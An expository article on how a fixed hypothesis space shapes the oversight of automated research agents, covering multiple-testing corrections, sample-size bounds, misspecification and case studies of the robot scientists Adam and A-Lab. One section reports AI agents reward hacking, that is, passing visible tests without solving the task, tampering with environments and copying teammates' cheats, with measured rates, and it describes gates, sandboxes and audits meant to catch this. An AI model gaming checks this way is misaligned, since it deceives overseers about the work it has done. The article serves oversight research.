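# How a fixed hypothesis space affects the oversight of automated research agents

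## What a hypothesis space is and what fixing it settles

A hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses, designs or methods that a system can propose. The term comes from machine learning, where a program searches a set of candidate rules for one that fits its data. It also applies to automated research agents, which are computer systems that propose explanations or methods, test them by experiment or calculation, and use the results to choose what to try next. An agent cannot propose anything outside its space, however much data it collects.

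Older systems searched a designer-fixed space, which their builders specified before the first experiment and the systems could not extend. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), a study of hypothesis discovery from Virginia Tech and Amazon, describes early systems as working over fixed variables and predefined families of hypotheses. The robot scientist Adam, for instance, drew its hypotheses about yeast genes from a fixed model that its builders supplied. Agents built on large language models use open-ended generation, in which no list or restrictive grammar limits the hypotheses they can write. A hypothesis can be a paragraph of English or a page of general-purpose code. This change matters for oversight because a person can read a list of candidates before a run starts but cannot read everything a language model might write.

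*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) introduces a puzzle for testing AI research systems. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts some rows and rejects others, and the system must work out the rule from labelled rows. Suppose that each row has six symbols and that the designer allows only rules about the colour at a given position, such as "the fourth symbol is red", either alone or in pairs joined by "and". Six positions and four colours give 24 single conditions. There are 15 ways to choose two positions and 16 ways to colour them, so the pairs add 240. This small hypothesis space has 264 rules, which a person could read in a few minutes. The full puzzle also has rules about counts, order and parity, such as "the number of squares is even". None of the 264 colour rules expresses that,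 so a system confined to them will never propose it.

### How designers fix a space

One way to fix a hypothesis space is to supply a logical vocabulary, a handful of predicates that every hypothesis must be built from. In an example from *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021), the task is to describe how a list loses its last element, and the vocabulary includes "is empty" and "is the tail of" (the tail is the list without its first element). One hypothesis says that list A becomes list B when A is empty and B is its tail. This fails to cover the example in which 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2. Adding conditions can only make the hypothesis cover less, so the failure also rules out every version with added conditions.

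A grammar works in a similar way, with rules for building larger expressions out of smaller ones. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar for equations that describe how a system changes over time. Its program can add an interaction between variables, a saturation effect, an outside force, a dependence on the past, a hidden variable or a change in how the instrument reads the state, and can combine these up to a length limit. Systems that search for computer programs often use grammars too.

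Parameter ranges are simpler. A laboratory robot, for example, might choose only a temperature between 20 and 90 °C and one of three solvents. A code template leaves parts of a working program for the system to fill in. Luo and colleagues recount that The AI Scientist, a program that writes machine-learning papers, relied on such templates in its first version but not in its second. The narrowest device is a plain list. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes a system with five candidate changes to a wine-classification program, including rescaling the input data and discarding the less useful measurements.

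Many systems allow more than a fixed list of hypotheses but less than free prose. In *Searching for What Matters*, a hypothesis is a record with five fields: the variables, the form of their relationship with the outcome, its direction, the population it holds for, and its size. In one such record, going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the probability of losing the customer by six percentage points, for all customers. The system receives a table of 53 to 65 variables and no hint about which of them matter, so it has a huge number of possible records to choose from. Even so, a finding can get credit in the evaluation only if it fits the five fields.

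Ross King, one of Adam's builders, writes, "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) concludes that open-ended discovery depends on inventing new concepts. The hypothesis language surely sets an upper limit on what a system can discover, but it is a poor guide to what the system will discover within that limit. The best agent in *Searching for What Matters* recovered 51% of the mechanisms that the researchers had planted in the data, although the format could express all of them, and most failures came after the agent had found a relevant variable. In *HypoSpace* (2025), a test built on spaces small enough to enumerate, that year's language models recovered none of the complex expressions in the logic task. When an agent writes general-purpose code, the language excludes almost nothing, and most of the narrowing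 probably comes from the agent's training and search habits.

### Four things a designer can fix

Designers also make decisions about the question, the permitted actions and the measure of success. Sargsyan's wine classifier has a fixed version of each:

- The question: does any change improve on a simple baseline classifier? Fixing the question leaves open which changes to consider and how to carry them out.
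- The hypothesis space: the five candidate changes. A language model still writes the code for each one, and that code can do things the hypothesis never mentions, such as opening the file that holds the test data.
- The action space: everything the system can do, such as run an experiment, edit code or use a network. Sargsyan's design includes a sandbox in which the test data do not exist. Limits on action leave the agent free to propose whatever it likes, though it can test only what those actions allow.
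- The scorer: the fixed test, benchmark, instrument reading or proof checker that decides whether a proposal succeeded. In this case a separate program compares the two classifiers on data that the agent's code has not touched. A fixed scorer leaves open every route to a good score.

Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the designers wanted to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, groups several mechanisms under the term: exploiting a learned model of the reward, passing the visible test cases without solving the task, tampering with the environment where the code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. A short list of hypotheses prevents none of these if the agent can write arbitrary code for each hypothesis.

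Agents cheat often enough that an overseer has to plan for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Rates vary widely between models. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

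### Levels of autonomy

King sorts research systems into six levels by how much people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs calculations or searches on request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task autonomy | Carries out one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
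| 2: workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses results and updates a model within a predefined question and experimental space | Specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4: research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions, generates hypotheses and runs experiments within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
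| 5: open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and experimental methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

Level 3 is defined by a closed loop, in which the system picks an experiment, runs it, interprets the result and picks the next without human intervention. People fix the question, the available experiments and the objective beforehand. King's definition does not mention the hypothesis language, so a level 3 system could write its explanations freely but still have only a narrow set of experiments to test them. At level 4 the system sets its own smaller questions, and at level 5 it can change the terms in which it describes the problem.

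King adds that the hypothesis languages, objectives and permissible actions of present systems are "largely predetermined". This description fits robotic laboratories better than language-model agents, which already write their hypotheses in English even where someone else supplies the objective and the tools.

An earlier scale, from Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, also runs from 0 to 5, but it grades how much of a laboratory's work is automated, from handling samples to deciding on the next step. They deliberately left the scope of the research undefined, so a laboratory that adjusts a single recipe could reach the top of their scale, while King would place it at level 3.

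Neither scale measures danger. King asks developers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk, and points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. A level 3 laboratory that handles toxic reagents can also injure people in ways that a level 5 program confined to pure mathematics cannot.

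### False successes from many tests

A system that tests many hypotheses will find some that succeed by luck. Suppose a test at the 5% level passes a false hypothesis one time in twenty. Across twenty independent false hypotheses, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Across a thousand, the expected number of false successes is 50. Sargsyan imagines a system that tests two thousand false hypotheses overnight and presents its owners with about a hundred false successes in the morning.

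This risk depends on the number of tests, not the size of the space. An agent that could propose a million hypotheses but tests only twenty runs the same risk as an agent that has only twenty. But if the agent first looks through the data and then tests the twenty hypotheses that seem most promising on the same data, it has in effect also tested all the ones it passed over. King therefore asks analysts to count the whole search process, not just the analysis that the system reports.

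The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests: twenty tests at 0.25% each bring the chance of any false success back to 5% at most. The analyst has to know the number in advance. Other standard methods wait until all the results are in. With a designer-fixed list both are easy. An open-ended agent produces hypotheses one at a time with no natural end, and for this case Sargsyan uses a procedure called LORD (levels based on recent discovery), which treats the error rate as a budget. The threshold for test number t is

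γ(t)·W₀ + (α − W₀)·Σ γ(t − τ)

where α is the target rate, W₀ is the part of it available at the start, the weights γ add up to 1 and shrink over time, and the sum runs over the times τ of earlier discoveries. Each test spends some of the budget and each discovery earns some back. In Sargsyan's illustration the second of the five wine hypotheses has a p-value (the chance of so good a result if the change made no difference) of 0.048. It would pass at 5%. The LORD threshold at that point is 0.00247, and it fails.

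Across two thousand simulated hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries under the naive method were false, compared with about 1% under Sargsyan's system. The procedure doesn't need a list of hypotheses, but every test must go through the same account and every p-value must be valid, so Sargsyan combines it with a fixed test program and hidden data.

### The bound for a finite space

A finite space that the designers declare in advance carries a guarantee that free generation lacks. Write |H| for the number of hypotheses in the space, ε for the error rate that the designers will tolerate, and δ for the probability with which they will let the guarantee fail. They need m examples, where

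m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many independent examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the space that fits them all is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases of the same kind. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) credits the proof to the computer scientist David Haussler.

*Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sets out the argument. A bad hypothesis, meaning one with an error rate above ε, agrees with a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all of m random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

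The bound grows only with the logarithm of the size of the hypothesis space. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is 86 examples for the 264 colour rules, 100 for a space of 1,000 hypotheses and 169 for a space of 1,000,000. Even free code yields a finite space if the designers cap its length, but that space can be so large that its logarithm is large too. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand characters at eight bits each, and the bound for them is roughly 55,500 examples.

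The proof requires the space to be declared before anyone sees the data. If an agent reads the 100 examples and then writes a rule that recites their labels, the rule is certain to agree with all 100, however badly it does on new cases, and the first step of the proof no longer applies. New data can restore the guarantee. If the agent must freeze its hypothesis before facing a held-out test, which it never sees or optimises, the space at that moment contains one member. With |H| = 1, the bound requires 30 new examples. An overseer of an open-ended agent can therefore have this guarantee too, but needs new data whenever the agent learns the result and tries again.

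### When nothing in the space fits

A hypothesis space is misspecified if it does not contain the true explanation. The bound does not help in that case, because it applies to hypotheses that match every example, and there may be none. Suppose the true rule in the symbol puzzle is that the number of squares is even. Each of the 264 colour rules then gives the wrong label about half the time, so about twenty rows will usually eliminate them all. The designer then knows that the space is wrong, but not which hypothesis is missing from it.

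Real measurements are noisy, so designers usually settle for the hypothesis with the fewest errors. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives the sample size for this case as (2/ε²)·ln(2|H|/δ). For the same ε and δ, that means 2,120 examples for a thousand hypotheses and 3,501 for a million. A sample of this size yields a hypothesis close to the best in the space, but the best may still be bad. Probabilities can obscure this. If one model gives the observed data a probability of 0.001, a second gives them 0.0001, and both were considered equally likely beforehand, a program that considers only these two will report 91% confidence in the first. King warns against relying on this kind of comparison alone and recommends checking whether each model predicts the data well in absolute terms.

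The choice of experiments can keep a system from discovering that its hypothesis space is wrong. Ma and colleagues describe a model that has one unknown number, which experiment A measures, and that wrongly assumes experiment B gives an average of zero. A system that always picks the experiment most informative about the unknown number will only ever run A, so it will never discover the mistake. They propose testing the whole class of models at once. The program compares how well a rival predicted the results with how well the best-fitting setting of the current class fits them, and rejects the class when the ratio of the first to the second is large enough. They tried this on 200 simulated systems whose true mechanism lay outside the grammar. The program correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88% of them and endorsed a false model in 5.5%. These results are good, but they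 come from simulations, and the method requires a class defined precisely enough for a computer to find its best fit.

Opening a hypothesis space to new hypotheses makes it more likely to contain the truth, but also makes errors harder to notice. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which studies robots that infer people's aims from their movements, notes that some hypothesis may always fit in a very expressive space, so the robot mistakes a missing concept for slight noise. A poor fit is also ambiguous. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) distinguishes data too weak to test a representation from data good enough to expose a real gap in it. An agent that confuses the two can blame any failure on weak data, or treat weak data as grounds for discarding any theory.

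### What an overseer can do before, during and after a run

| When | Step | Does it need a space that someone can list? |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Read every candidate and remove the dangerous ones | Yes |
| Before | Work out the sample size from the finite-space bound | It needs a finite space declared in advance, but nobody has to read it |
| Before | Fix the scorer, hide the held-out data, install physical safeguards | No |
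| During | Measure how much of the space the system has explored | Yes |
| During | Test whether the whole space is inadequate | It needs a formal definition of the space |
| During | Check each proposal before it may run | No |
| During | Charge every test to an error budget | No |
| After | Audit the logs and code | No |
| After | Test the finding again on new data | No |

Reading the list in advance is the one safety step that a designer-fixed space allows and open-ended generation rules out. However, King notes that an AI planner may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence, which a reader who approves each entry separately will miss. King therefore wants laboratory equipment to have interlocks that work independently of the planner, and humans to authorise hazardous or irreversible actions. Data hidden from the agent also need safeguards. Sargsyan's sandbox keeps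 the test file away from the agent's code, but it cannot hide a public dataset that ships inside a software library, and the main program in the current release does not yet call the sandbox.

Once the agent writes its own hypotheses, a proposal gate, a check that each proposal must pass before it may run, has to replace advance reading. The gate's errors accumulate in the same way as false successes. If it misses each dangerous proposal with a 1% chance, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of a hundred dangerous proposals. Rejected proposals may also influence other agents. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, so where agents share a record of their work, the gate should probably keep rejected proposals out of it.

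Audits after the run work on any kind of space, provided the overseer keeps the right material. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in the output of AI research systems. The model judged 51% of cases correctly, about chance level, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Checking the findings themselves takes more work. *When AI Does Science* (2025) reports attempts to refute three radiation biology hypotheses from KOSMOS, an autonomous research system. One hypothesis, about the gene CDO1, held up. Another rested on data that the auditors could not distinguish from noise.

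## Adam: hypotheses about yeast genes from a fixed model

Adam is a robotic laboratory that Ross King and colleagues built at Aberystwyth University in Wales to study the genes of baker's yeast. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment, and *The Automation of Science* (2009) presents its main results. Adam is the clearest example of a system whose designers fixed its hypothesis space. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Adam's builders engineered the logical model of the organism, the assays (measurement procedures), the search space and the hardware in advance.

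The builders also chose the question Adam investigated. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and a gene holds the instructions for making it. Biologists knew of some reactions in yeast but didn't know which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Adam had to find the genes for these "orphan" enzymes.

### From the model to a hypothesis

Adam's starting knowledge was a model of yeast metabolism, the network of reactions that turns nutrients into more yeast. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* (Whelan and King, 2008) describes it as a collection of logical facts about 1,087 reactions and 821 metabolites, the small molecules that the reactions consume and produce. The model contains 940 known genes and 226 placeholders for unidentified genes.

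To predict whether yeast will grow, a program starts with the nutrients in the growth medium, runs every reaction whose ingredients are present, adds the products, and repeats until no new compounds appear. If the cell then has every compound on a list of essentials, such as the amino acids, the model predicts normal growth. Deleting a gene removes any reaction that depends on that gene alone. The model records whether a compound is present, but not how much.

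Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material* sets out six steps from this model to a hypothesis:

1. Find the reactions in the model that have no known gene.
2. Keep those whose loss should affect growth, because the model can no longer find a path from the nutrients to the essential compounds.
3. Look up the enzyme class of each reaction, a four-part number in an international classification.
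4. Find genes in other organisms that encode enzymes of that class.
5. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
6. Propose that these yeast genes encode the missing enzyme.

The last two steps rely on evolution. Genes with similar sequences probably descend from a common ancestor and may still do the same job.

Every hypothesis therefore pairs one yeast gene with one enzyme class. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) gives the example encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'), where the first code names a gene and the second a class. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and Aberystwyth University's *Protocol for Hypothesis Generation by BioInformatics* reports 229 reactions with no known gene, so the language allows at most about 1.4 million pairs. The similarity search reduces these to a ranked list for each enzyme. If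 no other organism in the database has a known gene for the class, the search has no starting point and Adam proposes no hypothesis.

The second step depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. Whelan and King found that the model was no better than a rule that always predicts growth at identifying the genes yeast cannot live without (81% accuracy against 82%). The model did better than that rule in two of three comparisons with data on growth in a defined medium.

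### How the model and the stock of chemicals fixed the experiments

Adam tested its hypotheses on deletion strains, which each lack one gene. For each hypothesis, a program listed the metabolites within two reactions of the proposed enzyme and kept those the laboratory had in stock. Adam then grew the deletion strain and normal yeast, both with and without one of these metabolites added. A 96-well plate held 24 repeats of each of the four combinations.

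If the hypothesis was correct, the supplement should affect the growth of the deletion strain and normal yeast differently. Adam could measure only how much light passed through the cultures, which indicates how much yeast they contain. A statistical program determined whether the two responses differed. Biologists at the University of Cambridge had designed the media and growth conditions.

The stock of chemicals also limited which experiments an earlier robot from the same project could run. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King, Whelan and colleagues had this robot rediscover the roles of certain genes in the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had deletion strains for eight genes and a stock of 9 of the pathway's 22 metabolites. It could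 add these singly or in pairs, which allowed 45 experiments per gene and 360 in total. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days.

The robot chose experiments that minimised the expected cost of eliminating the wrong hypotheses, and it stopped after at most five rounds, or about ten days. Its choices were competitive with those of human scientists, and they reduced costs 3-fold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment and 100-fold compared with choosing at random. For five of the eight genes, it could only narrow the answer to a group of two to four enzymes, because the laboratory lacked the metabolites to narrow it further. Adam later repeated the task with slightly better results. The cost savings only measure how efficiently a robot searches a hypothesis space that already contains the right answers.

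### One enzyme from start to finish

The enzyme 2-aminoadipate:2-oxoglutarate aminotransferase carries out one step in the pathway fungi use to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists have studied it since the 1950s, partly because animals use a different pathway, which makes the enzyme a possible target for antifungal drugs.

Adam's database held only one gene for this enzyme class, from the brown rat. A similarity search with the rat gene found three candidates in yeast, YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W, and Adam proposed that each encodes the enzyme. The three suitable supplements in stock were lysine, 2-aminoadipate and saccharopine. The growth results were consistent with all three hypotheses, with p-values of 0.033 for YER152C, 0.0084 for YJL060W and less than 0.0001 for YGL202W.

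Growth is indirect evidence about an enzyme, so the researchers purified the three proteins and tested them in enzyme assays. All three carried out the reaction. The researchers also built strains that lacked two of the genes:

- Without YGL202W and YJL060W, the yeast died.
- Without YGL202W and YER152C, it responded more strongly to the supplements than when either gene alone was missing.
- Without YJL060W and YER152C, it behaved much like yeast that lacked only YJL060W.

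They concluded that Adam was right about YJL060W and YGL202W and probably right about YER152C. Adam could not have made the double deletions itself, because its freezer held only strains missing a single gene.

Later sources only partly support this result. By September 2024, the official name of YER152C in a US reference database was the function that Adam had proposed (NCBI, *2-aminoadipate transaminase*). But a 2023 review, *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, describes the enzyme as "poorly known" and counts two versions of it in yeast, not three.

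### What happened to the twenty hypotheses

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve were new and had growth evidence with a p-value below 0.05. Six already had good support in published papers, but that support was missing from Adam's database. The researchers treated these six as a check on the method, although Adam's evidence for one was weak. The evidence for one new hypothesis was not statistically significant, and one hypothesis was probably wrong. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King gives a slightly different count: twelve new, seven already known and one apparently wrong.

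The word "confirmed" therefore needs some care. The enzyme assays covered only three genes, one of which (YGL202W) was among the six with earlier support. Ten of the twelve new findings rested on growth data alone, the same kind of evidence that supported the probable error.

Correcting for the number of tests would not have caught that error. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests requires a p-value below 0.0025, and 13 of the 20 hypotheses meet that threshold, including the one that was probably wrong, which has a p-value below 0.0001. The hypotheses about YJL060W and YER152C, which the enzyme assays later supported, both miss it.

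### The BCY1 error

Adam proposed that the gene YIL033C, also called BCY1, encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that splits the amino acid glutamine into glutamate and ammonia. The model predicted that 11 metabolites would affect yeast without this enzyme differently from normal yeast. All 11 affected the strain without BCY1, which was strong evidence by the usual standards.

The researchers found good experimental evidence in the literature that BCY1 has a regulatory role. Creamer, Hubbard and colleagues (2022), in *Yeast Protein Kinase A Isoforms*, explain that it encodes the only regulatory part of protein kinase A, an enzyme that controls many other proteins. The Bcy1 protein keeps the kinase inactive until the cell detects glucose and produces a signalling molecule called cyclic AMP. The active kinase then promotes fermentation and cell division and inhibits respiration and carbohydrate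 storage. Without BCY1, cyclic AMP no longer controls the kinase, and the yeast becomes sensitive to heat and starvation. Such a strain could respond abnormally to many supplements whether or not it has a working glutaminase.

Adam's model could not represent this. Its facts connect genes to enzymes and enzymes to reactions, but none describes one protein controlling another. The model includes cyclic AMP, but Whelan and King listed it among the compounds that are always present, so its level can't rise or fall. The hypothesis space was misspecified for this gene, and a false hypothesis inside it fitted the data well.

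More data of the same kind could not have exposed the mistake. Each experiment tested whether deleting the gene changed the yeast's response to a supplement. Suppose that the deletion made no difference and each supplement had a 5% chance of showing a false effect, independently of the others. The chance of 11 false effects would be 0.05¹¹, or about 5 in a quadrillion. The data can therefore rule out "no difference" almost completely. But the choice between a glutaminase and a regulator depends on a different calculation:

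odds after n tests = odds before × [P(effect if glutaminase) / P(effect if regulator)]ⁿ

If an effect is equally probable under both explanations, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same, whether n is 11 or 11,000. The real probabilities may well differ, but Adam had no model of regulation, so it could not calculate the probability for a regulator.

Experiments with metabolites far from glutamine in the network might have helped distinguish a glutaminase from a regulator. Losing a glutaminase should have little effect on how yeast responds to these metabolites, while losing a regulator might affect many of those responses. However, Adam chose only metabolites within two reactions of the proposed enzyme. Testing the purified protein for glutaminase activity would have been more direct, but Adam could only grow yeast. Either test could have provided evidence against the glutaminase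 hypothesis, but Adam would still have been unable to propose the regulatory one.

The error is only probable, because BCY1 could do both jobs. Mutants with a faulty BCY1 are sensitive to a shortage of ammonium, which would fit the loss of an enzyme that releases ammonia.

Sparkes and colleagues argue that an error in a public database will most likely lead the robot to propose a false hypothesis that its experiments then refute. This is plausible for a wrong link between a gene and an enzyme. BCY1 fits this argument less well because the experiments supported the hypothesis. Sparkes and colleagues accept that the missing background knowledge was a weakness and expect a better model to fix it.

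Such a model has been hard to build. Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, studied YGR067C, a gene they suspected of regulating respiration. The researchers supplied the hypothesis themselves, and Adam's successor, Eve, grew the yeast. The researchers then used two models of metabolism to predict whether the activity of each gene would rise or fall when YGR067C was missing. A logical model was right 2% of the time, largely because it predicted no change for most genes, and a model based on reaction rates was right about 20% of the time. The measurements did suggest that YGR067C regulates genes for respiration. A person can state this hypothesis in one English sentence, but it is still difficult to derive accurate predictions from it.

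### What reviewers could check

The narrow hypothesis language made Adam's work unusually easy to review. Anyone could list the hypotheses, trace each one to the model and databases, and repeat its test by hand. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* has a separate file for each of the 20 genes, including BCY1. The team also published code on the university's *Informatics* page so that others could hold the Robot Scientist accountable.

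The complete log connects Adam's conclusions to 6.6 million growth measurements through over 10,000 research units, such as studies, trials and single replicates, nested ten levels deep. King, Liakata and colleagues (2011), in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, count 9,312 units for the gene investigation, so the larger total probably includes a later investigation that reused the data. A reviewer who doubts the result for YER152C can follow the log from the enzyme to the gene, the trial with lysine, and the first replicate, with its 298 growth readings and 51 readings from a preliminary stage. King and colleagues also used the log for new research, comparing 20 deletion strains with normal yeast, and found that removing non-essential enzymes generally improved growth.

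This kind of record makes procedural mistakes easier to find, but the BCY1 error was not procedural. Adam made a valid prediction from its model, and the measurements agreed with the prediction. The researchers found the problem by reading about the gene elsewhere. Two years after the results appeared, King wrote in Scientific American that, as far as he knew, no other group had tried to reproduce them.

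### How much autonomy was left

Once the builders had set everything up, Adam could run the whole cycle without intellectual help. It selected genes and supplements, arranged the plates, started as many as about 1,000 experiments a day and interpreted the results. This corresponds to level 3 on King's scale.

In practice, people still did a lot of work. The hardware and software often broke down, so a technician had to be nearby. The software modules also needed some human help to work together. Before Adam generated any hypotheses, the researchers corrected the model by hand wherever they noticed conflicts.

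The fixed action space made the physical risks easy to assess. Adam could take yeast strains from a freezer, add nutrients from a known stock and measure growth, and no hypothesis could lead it to do anything else. A safety reviewer could therefore examine the strains, chemicals and equipment once. A wrong entry for a gene was probably the greater risk, since other biologists might rely on it.

Some critics said Adam was more of a laboratory assistant than a scientist. Sparkes and colleagues reply that assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. An older objection comes from the 19th-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote that a computing machine can do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, Adam's discoveries were already implicit in its programming. This is largely true of the candidates, which followed from the model, the databases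 and the six steps, but not of the results, because only the growth experiments could show which candidates had support. Adam could use those results to add missing gene-enzyme links to its model, but its builders would have had to add regulation themselves.

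## A-Lab: when the true explanation lies outside the space

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates, by mixing and heating other powders. Its builders, led by the materials scientists Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, announced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Outside chemists soon objected that many of the products were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified. A correction in January 2026 changed the count to 36 out of 57, and the builders no longer describe the compounds as new to science.

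Adam's BCY1 error involved a single gene, but a gap in the A-Lab's candidate explanations may have affected two thirds of its reported successes.

### How the targets and recipes were chosen

According to the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the team drew the A-Lab's targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. They took compounds that were predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and had no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known structures. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a large collection of published syntheses. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to be stable in air. The team chose the final targets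 from these 146 based on which ingredients were easy to obtain, and the A-Lab could not add targets of its own.

For each target, a program proposed up to five recipes by analogy with 33,343 published procedures. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, the first recipe used the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus, and the next used a different phosphate, taken from a recipe for BaMg₂(PO₄)₂. If no recipe gave a powder that was more than half target, a planning program called ARROWS3 revised the ingredients and temperatures. It relied on the assumptions that solids react two at a time and that a recipe should avoid intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the last step. With CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first recipes led to intermediates that left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. A new combination of ingredients led to an intermediate that left 77 thousandths, and the final powder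 was 75% target.

For the target CaTiNiP₂O₉, Szymanski and colleagues list three sources of calcium, one of titanium, three of nickel and two of phosphate, which make 18 combinations. With four temperatures, there are 72 possible experiments. ARROWS3 found that every combination led to one of two dead ends, and it stopped. Its options did not include regrinding a sample and heating it again, a standard remedy for slow reactions. When people tried regrinding or higher temperatures on 11 failed targets, two of them formed.

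### What the robots did

Robot arms carried samples between three stations. The first weighed and mixed the powders, the second heated them for four hours in one of four furnaces, and the third ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. The builders fixed this sequence and the range of the scan. People refilled the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults, which affected about 3.9% of operations over a year and a half. The A-Lab fits level 3 on King's scale because people set its targets and experiments.

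### How the software judged success

When X-rays hit a crystal, its regularly spaced atoms scatter them strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The angles of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which elements sit where. A powder may contain several phases (distinct crystalline substances) whose peaks overlap.

The team trained a separate neural network for each target, using simulated patterns of the target and of phases in the ICSD that share its elements. To analyse a sample, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of some connections removed. It reported the phase that most versions predicted, and its confidence was the share of versions that predicted it. Every version could predict only phases in the training data, so if the right phase is missing, all 100 can predict the same wrong one.

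A second program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. The team had trained this program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound to reduce the overall mismatch. The scorer counted a target as made if it accounted for more than half the powder.

The A-Lab received no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so it had to rely on the structures the Materials Project had computed for them. If chemists already knew a different version of a target, it was probably not among the candidates.

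### Ordered and disordered crystals

In table salt, sodium and chlorine atoms occupy alternating positions. Suppose that potassium replaces half the sodium. The two metals could alternate regularly, making an ordered crystal, or occupy the metal positions at random, making a disordered one. The positions themselves are just as regular in both cases. Chemists describe each metal position in the disordered crystal as half sodium and half potassium.

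Ordering often adds peaks to the X-ray pattern or changes the heights of existing ones, because the ordered arrangement repeats over a longer distance or has less symmetry. The difference can be very small if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, since they then scatter X-rays almost equally.

The calculations behind the Materials Project need a whole atom at each position, so every structure in the database is ordered. Methods for approximating disorder exist, but they can take a lot of computation or be inaccurate. As a result, the database can list an ordered structure as a new compound when chemists have known a disordered version for decades.

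### The critique

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined 43 products: the original 41 and the two that formed after human intervention. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which less than half the powder was target. Among the 36 successes, the critics found four kinds of error, some of which overlap:

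| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| A very poor fit between the model and the measured pattern | 18 |
| A fit that used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A correct identification of a compound already in the literature | 3 |

Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none of the four problems, and mineralogists had already described it as a natural mineral in 2023. Five of the other products belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. The critics concluded that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted and that none of the 43 was new.

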